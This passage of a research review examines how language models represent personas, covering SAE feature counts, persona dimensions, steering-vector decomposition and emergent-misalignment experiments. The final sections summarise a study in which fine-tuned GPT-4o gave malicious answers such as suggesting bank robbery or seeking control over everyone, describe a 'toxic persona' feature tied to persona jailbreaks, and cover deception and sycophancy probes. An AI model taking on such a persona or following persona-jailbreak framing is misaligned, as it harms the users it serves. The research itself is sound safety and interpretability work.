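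| Present for all four characters and the Assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 |

By this measure, each speaker has roughly 50 to 100 of the selected features at each layer. Most of the features the four characters share also belong to the Assistant, and the overlap shrinks in later layers.

Many of the remaining features have meanings we would expect if personas were sums of nameable parts. The researchers labelled each feature by how steering with it changed the text. Some features made the tone gritty or childlike, and others introduced a subject, such as teaching or heavy machinery. Layer 9 had only 7 features of these two kinds, while layer 17 had 72 and layer 22 had 78. At layer 17, Jane's features included "teacher" and "friendly", and the robot's included "robots" and "analytical".

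The characters also kept parts of the Assistant's personality. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers, including the dog. Another feature, which represents being a language model called Gemma, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the character. Characters in stories showed almost none of the Assistant's personality. At layers 17 and 22, the features that bring out the Assistant's traits or identity had no measurable share of their activity in the stories.

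This overlap is mildly encouraging for a sparse persona direction, because features that are equally strong for a character and the Assistant cancel out of the persona vector. But a feature can count as shared even if it is twice as strong for one speaker as for another, in which case half of the larger value remains after the subtraction. The 24 shared features at layer 9 may therefore still contribute to the difference between a character and the Assistant.

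### Two features for being in character

Two features at layer 9 distinguished immersed writing from the Assistant's usual detached style. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active on at least one token.

| Speaker or task | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Jamy, the janitor | 100% | 100% |
| Jane, the teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
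| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Poppy, the dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a story already begun | 20.5% | 100% |

Steering with these features made characters more vivid and literary, while steering against them made the model sound like an assistant describing or attempting a role. Danilov and colleagues say the features help produce a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, but stress that the two features are neither necessary nor sufficient for it and are not a complete list of those involved. Feature 133 was also active for the default Assistant in 23% of samples involving stress and 16% of those involving anger. In some of these samples, the Assistant became theatrical even though no one had asked it to play a role.

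The same two features are active whether the model plays a janitor or a dog, so they cannot specify the character, unlike the toxic persona feature that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes in GPT-4o. A model could use a few features to start role-playing and many others to represent the character.

### How selection rules change the count

*Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan, 2025) found far more features per persona, with 620 to 1,369 "signature features" for each of eight personas in Gemma 2 2B. It used attribution graphs, which trace how features at earlier layers contribute to later features and to the model's output. On average, two personas shared 21.3% of their features.

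Different counting rules could explain most of the gap between a thousand features and fifty to a hundred. Murugan's features come from multiple layers, though they are concentrated in layers 21 to 24, whereas Danilov and colleagues counted each layer separately. If Murugan's features were spread evenly over the model's 26 layers, each layer would have only 24 to 53. An attribution graph can also include a feature that contributes to one particular word, but that feature would fail a filter that requires activity in 40% of samples.

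The 40% filter is based on a guess about feature splitting. If an SAE splits one underlying feature into 2.5 narrower ones, each might be active in about 1/2.5 = 40% of the samples that contain it. Danilov and colleagues had not measured splitting in their SAE, so they chose 2.5 based on other SAEs, where the average ranged from about 1.5 to 3. Splitting factors of 1.5 and 3 would have given thresholds of 67% and 33%, respectively. They acknowledge that other thresholds could change the exact counts, although the main patterns also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

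The rule for when two personas share a feature matters as well. Suppose four features have these average strengths for Jane and the robot:

| Feature | Jane | Robot | Shared at 70%? | Shared at 50%? | Shared at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite questions | 10 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short sentences | 10 | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| School vocabulary | 10 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Machinery | 1 | 10 | No | No | No |

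The percentage is how strong a feature must be for the weaker speaker, relative to the stronger one, to count as shared. The overlap is one, two or three features out of four, depending only on this threshold.

Overlap figures can also have different denominators. Murugan's 21.3% appears to be an average Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number that either persona has. Two personas with 1,000 features each and a Jaccard similarity of 0.213 share about 350, so more than a third of each persona's features also belong to the other. Adding more personas to a comparison can only reduce the number of features that all of them share. If each persona independently had an 80% chance of having a given feature, two would share it 64% of the time and all five would share it 33% of the time.

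Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, counted individual coordinates of the activation vector. They gave Llama 3 8B statements that would fit one of 14 personas, such as a utilitarian, a political conservative or a highly agreeable person. At the last token of each statement, they compared each of the last layer's 4,096 coordinates with its usual range on statements that didn't fit the persona. A search algorithm then picked the set of coordinates that deviated most from their usual ranges.

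All five ethical personas shared 719 of these coordinates, compared with 386 for the four political personas and 312 for the five personality traits. Each persona also had between 15 and 227 coordinates that stood out for no other persona in its group. These numbers are not counts of features, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. The model was also reading someone's opinions rather than speaking as that person.

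The three studies agree that personas differ more in later layers. Cintas and colleagues found large differences only in the final third of the layers of three models, Murugan found them concentrated in layers 21 to 24, and in Gemma 3 the overlap between personas shrank with depth. An analyst who examines only an early layer may therefore conclude that a persona needs few features of its own, even though the model adds more later.

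### How many dimensions personas span

Lu and colleagues had 377 to 463 role vectors per model, because some roles had two vectors, one for answers fully in character and one for answers in which the model still called itself an AI. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on these vectors, which ranks components by how much of the variance each explains. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. For their separate set of trait vectors, it took 4, 4 and 7, respectively.

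The first component was very similar in all three models. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and evaluators. The default Assistant was near the end of this scale, but somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine components. The researchers defined an Assistant Axis pointing from the average role to the default Assistant, and found it was close to the first component. The other components were harder to name and less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran roughly from hives and swarms to teenagers and amateurs, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

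In a project on Gemma 3 27B, described on the blog of BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, comparing roles by their SAE features also produced an axis from the Assistant to role-play. The axis therefore doesn't depend on using raw activations.

Traits show a similar pattern. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied 385 pairs of opposites, such as joyful and miserable, in Qwen 2.5 7B. They prompted the model to act like fictional characters known for each extreme, then subtracted the average activation for one extreme from the average for the other. The first component explained 37% of the variance among the resulting vectors, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. The first was roughly intellectual competence and the second was warmth, the two main dimensions that psychologists have long found in people's impressions of others.

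They also compared the vectors with 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters. Across pairs of traits, similarity in the model had a correlation of 0.77 with how strongly the traits went together in the ratings. The correlation was still 0.71 after they removed pairs of near-synonyms. The low dimensionality therefore seems to reflect something about how people write about character, and is probably not just an accident of the prompts.

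"Low-dimensional" depends on a cutoff too. Suppose one component explains 50% of the variance, the next two explain 20% and 10%, and ten more explain 2% each. Two components reach 70%, but reaching 95% takes eleven. The participation ratio avoids a cutoff:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. If *n* components share the variance equally, the ratio is *n*. In the example it is about 3.3. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this ratio for Qwen3 at the last token of a role-play prompt, before the model has written anything. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the personas varied along fewer effective dimensions, especially near the last layer. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses a related measure, effective rank, and reports values of 1.85 to 3.74 for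 a set of eight persona vectors.

### What the main dimensions leave out

The 30% of variance that Lu and colleagues leave out could contain much of what makes one role different from a similar one. A teacher and a tutor may have nearly the same position on the main components, yet a user would notice if the model confused them. Each role also keeps only one average vector. (By contrast, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses repeated projection to find subspaces for personas.)

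Two personas can behave very differently even when their positions on the main axis are similar. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role, then made a harmful request in the next turn. Roles further from the Assistant led to harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Building a demon from these components would therefore require at least one that separates it from the angel.

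Lu and colleagues also found that the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 Assistant responses to prompts from real chats. They think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the response. The model answered as the Assistant throughout, so the share could be different in conversations with many personas. Still, this suggests that most of what an SAE has to reconstruct on a given token has little to do with who is speaking. So an L0 of 50 isn't evidence that a persona takes 50 features, because many of the 50 will represent things like chemistry, punctuation or the end of a sentence.

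Trait directions can also capture how a character talks but miss what the character is like. Geng and colleagues ran dialogue by 256 fictional characters through the model and compared the activations with their 385 trait vectors, which had been made without using these characters. The resulting profiles agreed moderately with human ratings (median correlation 0.33). Aladdin's profile was wrong because his clever talk made him look studious and disciplined. A persona vector made from short answers might similarly capture the schoolteacher's weary voice but miss the patience that appears only when a pupil is struggling.

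### Reading behaviour from three persona dimensions

If a few dimensions capture something general about personas, they should help researchers recognise a behaviour in unfamiliar settings. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a behaviour from a weighted sum of a model's activations. A probe for deception can work well on its training data but fail elsewhere because it has learned to detect the topic or prompt format instead.

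The researchers first had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They did the same with five sycophantic characters and five blunt ones. For each behaviour, the first principal component of the persona vectors cleanly separated the two groups. They then trained probes that received only an activation's position along the top three components, and tested them on ten datasets of deception and sycophancy.

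For most pairs of training and test datasets, these probes generalised better than probes that received the full activations. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, which would happen if the discarded dimensions contained clues specific to that dataset. Reducing thousands of inputs to any three can prevent overfitting, so Mahadik and Skapars also compared the results with random subspaces and the principal components of the datasets. They concluded that persona vectors are a useful starting point for probes that must work across datasets.

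The three dimensions worked better for some tasks than others. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The persona components improved transfer between the clusters, but it isn't clear whether the model has two kinds of sycophantic persona or whether the clusters result from how the researchers built the axis. Either way, recognising that a speaker is deceptive takes much less information than specifying a particular deceptive persona, such as a spin doctor.

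### Why low-dimensional does not mean sparse

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss the hypothesis that persona vectors form a low-dimensional space whose directions organise whole profiles of dispositions. But personas can be low-dimensional without being sparse, or the reverse. In the following example, each list gives the strengths of the same six features, whose directions are perpendicular.

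| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Schoolteacher | 3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1 | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Villain | 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Poet | 4, −2, 4, −2, 4, −2 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Features per persona | 6 | 1 |
| Dimensions spanned by the set | 2 | 4 |

Every persona in set A is a combination of two patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). The pirate, for example, is twice the first plus the second. Two numbers are therefore enough to specify any persona in the set, but each persona still uses all six features. The personas in set B are as sparse as possible, but they don't all fit in a two-dimensional space. Sparsity is measured for each persona relative to a dictionary, so it can't be inferred from the dimensionality of the whole set.

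Real personas could resemble set A. Suppose comforting phrases, exclamation marks and offers of help each have their own feature, and these features strengthen or weaken together as characters become warmer or colder. PCA would produce one dimension of warmth, while an SAE would produce a long list of features. Hundreds of features per persona and a handful of dimensions for all personas could therefore both be correct. However, the studies above used different models, and nobody has shown that this explains their results.

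The two patterns in set A could also become features of a new dictionary, and then every persona in the set would need only two features. The main components from Lu and colleagues would likewise make a very compact dictionary for roles. Descriptions of roles would then be short, but most would probably not be sparse, because they would use nearly all the components at once.

### Why observation cannot identify causes

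Suppose a prompt activates feature M, which makes the model write like a pirate, and feature R then responds to the pirate words. Both are active on 90% of the pirate's tokens and none of the Assistant's. If they are equally strong, they pass the same frequency filter and get the same weight in the persona vector. But R has no effect on the output, so only switching off M would stop the model from writing like a pirate. Arad and colleagues' feature for the word "primary" was the same kind of feature as R.

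Lu and colleagues took in-character answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B and ran them through the base version, which had never been trained as an assistant. The top three principal components of the role vectors were almost the same in both versions, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They reasonably infer that these dimensions already exist before a model becomes a chatbot. But the base version was only processing text that the chat version had written. This suggests that much of the structure in role vectors can come from reading a character's words and need not reflect the process that chose them.

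Interventions can separate the two possibilities, but they need good controls. Danilov and colleagues selected only features that had a consistent effect when they steered with them. They ran the same test on 50 random directions of similar strength at each layer, and 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Passing was therefore weak evidence that a feature mattered for a persona. The kind of effect was more informative. Some of the selected features brought out the Assistant's traits or identity, but none of the random directions did, and most of those had no clear effect of one type.

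In a preliminary check, switching off a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had tied to it. They suggest that other features contain the same information, or that the model recovers it from other tokens. So a feature can be enough to push a model towards a trait without being necessary for it.

Lu and colleagues also tested the Assistant Axis by steering three models away from the Assistant while asking them to play roles such as lawyer or debugger. The models normally still say they are an AI in these roles, but steering made them more likely to take on the role completely. Qwen, for example, invented human names and birthplaces for itself. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and both Gemma and Llama produced mystical, theatrical text when steered to extremes.

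They also used the axis to keep models in character as the Assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only when its position along the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula leaves the activation unchanged if its position is above the threshold and otherwise moves it back to the threshold. Applying it at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four capability tests.

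These experiments are much stronger evidence than the PCA alone that the axis affects behaviour, but they show control only over how firmly a model stays the Assistant. The prompts determined which persona appeared instead. The same push along the axis produced an economist from São Paulo when the prompt asked for an economist, and a software developer called Alex Carter when it asked for a debugger.

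## Attempts to break steering vectors into dictionary features

Researchers can test whether a working steering vector consists of a few SAE features by rewriting it as a weighted sum of features and steering with the sum instead. If it does, the sum should work about as well as the original vector. In 2024, several teams found that the sum often worked much worse.

### The first attempts

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports one success and one disappointment in GPT-2 XL, using an SAE with 131,072 features. The success involved an anger vector, which an earlier project had made by subtracting the model's activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger". The SAE's strongest feature on "Anger" clearly represented anger. Adding that feature alone produced more angry text than adding the full vector when both damaged the model's predictions equally.

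One vector, for talking about weddings, gave disappointing results. The researchers made it by taking the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and subtracting those on "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE broke this vector into a readable list of features, but they included plurals, blank spaces and the word "constantly" as well as weddings. When the researchers kept only the interpretable features of the positive sentence, the vector worked much worse. It improved a lot once they also subtracted the three to five strongest features found only in the negative sentence. These seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and the researchers could not explain why subtracting them helped.

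In *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) studied task vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without seeing any examples of it. In Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, they passed these vectors through an SAE and steered the model with the output. The vector for finding antonyms lost much of its effect, and the one for translating English into Spanish lost almost all of it.

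### Why the encoder gives the wrong features

Mayne and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder. They made their corrigibility vector from multiple-choice questions about changes to the model, such as whether it agrees to be less helpful to users on a free plan. They then fed the vector to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and did the same with a vector of zeros, which contains no information at all. These four features were among the five strongest for both:

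| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for the other six behaviours tested, including sycophancy and hallucination, so the list of features for sycophancy mostly reflects the SAE rather than sycophancy.

The cause is the encoder's bias. Feature 4888 has a large positive bias, which roughly cancels a negative component that ordinary activations have in that feature's direction. Taking a difference in means removes this component, so the feature activates strongly. Scaling the steering vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because it can't restore the missing component.

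The other problem is that SAE strengths can't be negative, but many of the true weights should be. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues took the 100 features whose average strength differed most between the positive and negative prompts. Between 44 and 58 of these 100 were stronger on the negative prompts, so about half the largest weights should be negative.

The encoder can also turn a negative weight on one feature into a positive weight on the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts. Its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. If a vector is −2 times the direction of feature 14004, its dot product with the direction of feature 3517 is −2 × −0.82 = 1.64. The encoder then gives feature 14004 a strength of zero and may activate feature 3517, which was rarely active on either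 the positive or the negative prompts.

An SAE's decomposition of a pirate vector could be misleading in the same way. If the vector mainly removed formal speech, and the features for formal speech and slang pointed in nearly opposite directions, the decomposition might show the vector adding slang. Mayne and colleagues point out that both descriptions could be correct in different contexts. The vector might reduce formality in a legal letter and add slang in a casual message. A single list of features may therefore not describe what a steering vector does in every context.

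### Other ways to find the weights

The SAE's feature directions may be useful even if its encoder isn't, so several teams kept the directions and found the weights in other ways.

Gradient pursuit starts with no features and adds them one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature that best matches the part of the vector not yet explained, then adjusts the weights of all the features chosen so far. Google DeepMind tried it on ordinary activations and got better reconstructions than the encoder produced with the same number of features. Dictionaries trained with a fairly high L0 worked best, even when gradient pursuit used only a few of their features.

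The method has been less reliable for steering vectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues could not get it to work on task vectors without modifications. In some cases, roughly the first 30 features it picked were active on most tokens and carried little information about the task.

neverix and colleagues (2024), in *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, used gradient pursuit to rebuild a sycophancy vector from three features in Phi-3 Mini. They then told the model that everyone should eat candy for every meal and asked whether it agreed. With the original vector, it said yes and called candy part of a balanced diet. With the three features, it typically opened with "Yes, I agree" and then explained why the idea was bad. In Gemma and Gemma 2, they found no sparse combination that reproduced the original effect.

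One of the three features responded to answers that were sometimes incorrect, another apparently to repeated phrases, and the third to text that follows a multiple-choice answer. The researchers had made the vector from multiple-choice questions, so it probably encoded the question format as well as sycophancy, which may explain what went wrong. A persona vector made from interview questions could similarly include features for interviews.

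Kharlapenko and colleagues had more success when they tuned the weights for the task itself. They started from the encoder's list of about 100 features and adjusted the weights so that the steered model predicted the right answers. A penalty for large weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving only about 8 to 15 features, and the new vectors worked as well as the originals or better. Kharlapenko and colleagues' *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* (2025) again found that a sparse sum of features approximates task vectors well.

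However, tuning searches for any short list of features that makes the model do the task, and that list need not resemble the original vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare the method to fine-tuning and rate its faithfulness to the original as low. It is therefore better evidence that a few features can control the model than that the original vector is a sparse combination of features. Tuning for a persona would also require a measure of success to optimise. Success is harder to measure for a persona than for a translation, which can be checked against the right answer, because there are many good ways to play a character such as a tired schoolteacher.

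In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) directly optimised the match to the original vector. They gave every dictionary feature a weight and an on/off switch, and trained both to maximise cosine similarity while keeping as few features on as possible. Their model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, accepts images as well as text, and their vectors changed how it described images. When they steered it towards "pizza" on a photograph of hay bales, for example, it described a picnic.

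The vectors rebuilt from 20 features steered about as well as the originals. The features with positive weights matched the new type of image, and those with negative weights matched the old one. An encoder restricted to positive strengths could not give this kind of result.

### Subtracting two lists of features

Mayne and colleagues suggested a remedy that they had not yet tested. Researchers can give the SAE the positive and negative activations separately, rather than their difference, and then subtract one list of feature strengths from the other. The SAE then handles only ordinary activations, and the differences in feature strength can be negative. The drawback is that each list has its own reconstruction error.

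Google DeepMind had already tried a version of this decomposition on the wedding steering vector. The resulting vector worked less well than the original at medium steering strengths and slightly better at low and high ones.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tried to break the direction that separates requests a model refuses from those it accepts into SAE features. They trained two SAEs of the same size on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on web text and the other on chat conversations. For each SAE, they ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between refused and accepted requests. They then kept the top few and refitted their weights to match the original direction.

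A single feature from the chat SAE matched the direction better than 32 features from the web SAE. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chats run through the base model, which had no chat training, matched the direction better than one trained on web text run through the chat model.

A dense decomposition may only mean that the dictionary was trained on too few examples, and studies that use general-purpose SAEs will probably overestimate how many features a persona needs.

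### How much of the effect a few features keep

Most of these studies test one or two lengths of list, so the numbers below are not minimum counts.

| Vector | Model | Features | Effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | GPT-2 XL | 1 | Stronger |
| Refusal | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 1 | Similar |
| Refusal | Phi-3 Mini | 2 | Similar or stronger |
| Translation and similar tasks | Phi-3 Mini | 8–15 | Similar or stronger, with tuned weights |
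| One type of image to another | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 20 | Similar |
| Sycophancy | Phi-3 Mini | 3 | Weaker |
| Sycophancy | Gemma and Gemma 2 | None found | Not reproduced |

None of these vectors represents a whole character, and the one most like a personality trait, sycophancy, gave the worst results. Anger gave better results, but Google DeepMind measured it by counting texts that contained words such as "idiot", so a feature that made the model more insulting would score well without producing a convincingly angry character.

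Using more features doesn't always help. When neverix and colleagues varied the number of features for refusal, a handful worked better than either more or fewer. They used only 100 test prompts and warn that the finding may not be robust, but it fits a result from Google DeepMind, whose wedding vector improved when the researchers removed the directions for blank spaces. If steering vectors contain irrelevant parts, a perfect reconstruction would reproduce those too.

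Features can also predict a trait without producing it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) studied five traits of AI agents, including autonomy and persistence, in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the strengths of SAE features, then summed the feature directions, weighted by the probe's weights, to get a steering vector. The probes for eagerness to use tools and for risk-taking used the same SAE and were almost equally accurate. Steering with the tool-use vector made the model use more tools on its own initiative, but steering with the risk-taking vector only suppressed what the model was already doing.

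### What a random dictionary would achieve

A large dictionary contains so many directions that some will match any vector slightly by chance. We can estimate the size of this effect using 16,384 random directions, the number of features in Mayne and colleagues' SAE, in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

The cosine similarity between a random direction and a given vector typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. The largest of 16,384 such values is about four times as big, or 0.09, so the best-matching direction explains less than 1% of the vector's squared length.

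Fifty directions do much better. Suppose each new one matched the unexplained part of the vector as well as the first matched the whole. Each would then explain about 0.75% of the squared length that remained, and the final cosine similarity would be

$$\sqrt{1 - (1 - 0.0075)^{50}} \approx 0.56$$

In practice, the matches get worse as the best directions run out, so a greedy method such as gradient pursuit would probably reach a cosine similarity a little below 0.5. A study that rebuilt a persona vector from fifty features with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would therefore have found almost no evidence that the vector is a sparse combination of those features.

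This estimate assumes that the directions are independent of one another and of the vector, and equally likely to point anywhere. It also allows negative weights and assumes that the method refits all the weights each time it adds a direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so both features and steering vectors may lie mostly in a space with fewer dimensions. If that space had 300 dimensions, the best random match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24, and a combination of fifty random directions could reach roughly 0.9.

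Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries perform better than chance. Google DeepMind got very poor results when it used gradient pursuit to rebuild ordinary activations from a random dictionary of the same size. Rajaram and colleagues instead tried to build random vectors from SAE features, and found this much harder than building their steering vectors.

A stricter test for personas would be to split the model's ordinary answers into two random groups and decompose the difference between their average activations. This difference would lie in the same part of activation space as a real persona vector but have no meaning. If it took equally few features, the persona's short list would not be evidence that the dictionary had captured the persona.

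### Training a dictionary on differences

The methods above use SAEs trained on ordinary activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, published in September 2026, describes a small SAE trained on differences between activations. Its feature strengths still can't be negative, but this matters less because a feature can represent the removal of something.

The researchers compared answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, using two layers each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each token's activation in the medical text with the most similar activation from the general text and subtracted one from the other. The pairing was meant to cancel out the token itself and leave the effect of its context. They then trained a 16-feature SAE on these differences, with about four features active at a time.

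To find out what each feature did, they steered with it and had another model describe the change. They discarded features that were irrelevant, unreliable or redundant, which left two to four per layer. At the later Qwen layer, the four remaining features covered cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications.

These features had more consistent effects than the full difference-in-means vector. For 128 general instructions, a second model named the most prominent concept that steering had added to the answer. The full vector added concepts ranging from mouse models to fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The average similarity between these concepts was 0.14 to 0.21, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 for those added by the individual features.

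Two controls weaken the result as evidence for sparsity. In the first, the researchers replaced the SAE's features with randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter. Eight of these differences passed across the four medical settings, compared with 14 SAE features. Those eight were less consistent than the SAE features but usually more consistent than the full vector, so some of the SAE features' gain in consistency over the full vector comes from the filter.

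The second control used singular value decomposition (SVD), which, like PCA, finds the directions that capture the most variation, without encouraging sparsity. In three of the four medical settings, the SVD directions were more consistent than the SAE features. On a different dataset, the SAE gained an advantage when the researchers raised the number of directions allowed from 16 to 128. The number that passed the filter rose from 7 to 33 for the SAE, but only from 7 to 11 for SVD. Only the SAE features became more specific.

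The researchers also scaled the full difference-in-means vectors to a suitable length and fed them to their SAEs. The reconstructions had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97 with the originals, whereas sixteen random directions would reach only about 0.07. However, the SAEs had been trained on the same kind of differences.

But each reconstruction used 9 to 14 of the 16 features, even though a typical single difference used about four. Averaging combined features that were active on different tokens, as with the pirate persona with 1,000 features.

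In a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones, the difference-in-means vector contained a component that worked against the intended behaviour. Removing that component made the vector more effective at the middle layer of both models, with much less change at the later layer. A villain vector could have a similar flaw if the model sometimes interrupted the villain's lines with moral disclaimers, because the average would then include some of the Assistant's disapproval.

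## Experiments that change one persona feature at a time

Researchers can start with a model that has taken on a new character, find the features that became more active, and steer with them one at a time. Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment. In one case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The fine-tuning data contained only bad car advice, so the rest of the character must have come from the model's earlier training.

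### From 2.1 million features to ten

The main study is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by a team at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code.

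To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model scored the malice of each answer from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers that got a 4 or 5. They discarded any answer that was garbled, off topic, obviously satirical or a refusal, and sampled another. The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers.

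The team's SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then searched for features that control misalignment:

1. They ran the 44 questions through the original model and nine misaligned copies, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased. The top 1,000 became candidates.
2. They steered the original model with each candidate, adding its direction at every token with 0.4 times the length of a typical activation.
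3. They took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each one at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, meaning garbled or off topic.
4. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment at these strengths.

Each feature is numbered by its rank in the first step, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase. None of features 1 to 9 was among the final ten, so the features that changed most were not the ones with the most control over the behaviour.

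The 10% limit matters because steering can easily damage a model's writing. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), compares steering with a single vector to a "blunt instrument". When steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Fine-tuning could change behaviour more subtly.

### The toxic persona and the sarcasm features

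Feature 10, which the researchers named the toxic persona, had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi fighter pilot joking about his attacks. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Its peak strength was higher on a random persona jailbreak than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

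When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this feature, its answers read like those of a comically evil character. When prompted to make one wish, it generated a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. When prompted to design a religion, it generated one with ritual sacrifice and instructions for followers to treat women and children as possessions. The answers combined cruelty, contempt and a desire for power, which supports the researchers' view that the feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

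Steering the misaligned copies in the opposite direction made them less misaligned. It almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The team also found a reason fine-tuning would strengthen this feature. They steered the original model with it and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Making the model more villainous is therefore an easy way to reduce the training loss on incorrect advice, even though it also affects answers on every other subject.

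Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Feature 89 responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, feature 31 to sarcasm in reported speech, and feature 55 to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chats, all three are most active when a user tells the model to be sarcastic. Their directions are more similar than those of random features but clearly not identical, which could be due to feature splitting. If so, a smaller dictionary might have had fewer than ten features for the same behaviour. The last three features respond to conflict in fan fiction, miscellaneous fiction and first-person narration.

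### Different features cause different bad behaviour

A single misalignment score can hide large differences between models. The researchers therefore used a broader set of 179 prompts to measure how often each model showed various kinds of bad behaviour, and called the result a misalignment profile.

| Change to GPT-4o | Distinctive result |
|---|---|
| Steering with feature 10 (toxic persona) | More illegal recommendations, but no more factual errors |
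| Steering with feature 31 (sarcasm and satire) | More factual errors |
| Steering with feature 55 (sarcasm in fiction) | More satirical or absurd answers |
| Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice | More illegal recommendations and absurd answers than with subtly wrong advice |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Fewer wrong answers than with bad advice, but more talk of control and privacy violations |

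No fine-tuned model had the same profile as any single feature. A model trained on obviously wrong advice recommends illegal acts, makes factual errors and gives absurd answers, and it takes at least two or three of the features to produce all of these behaviors.

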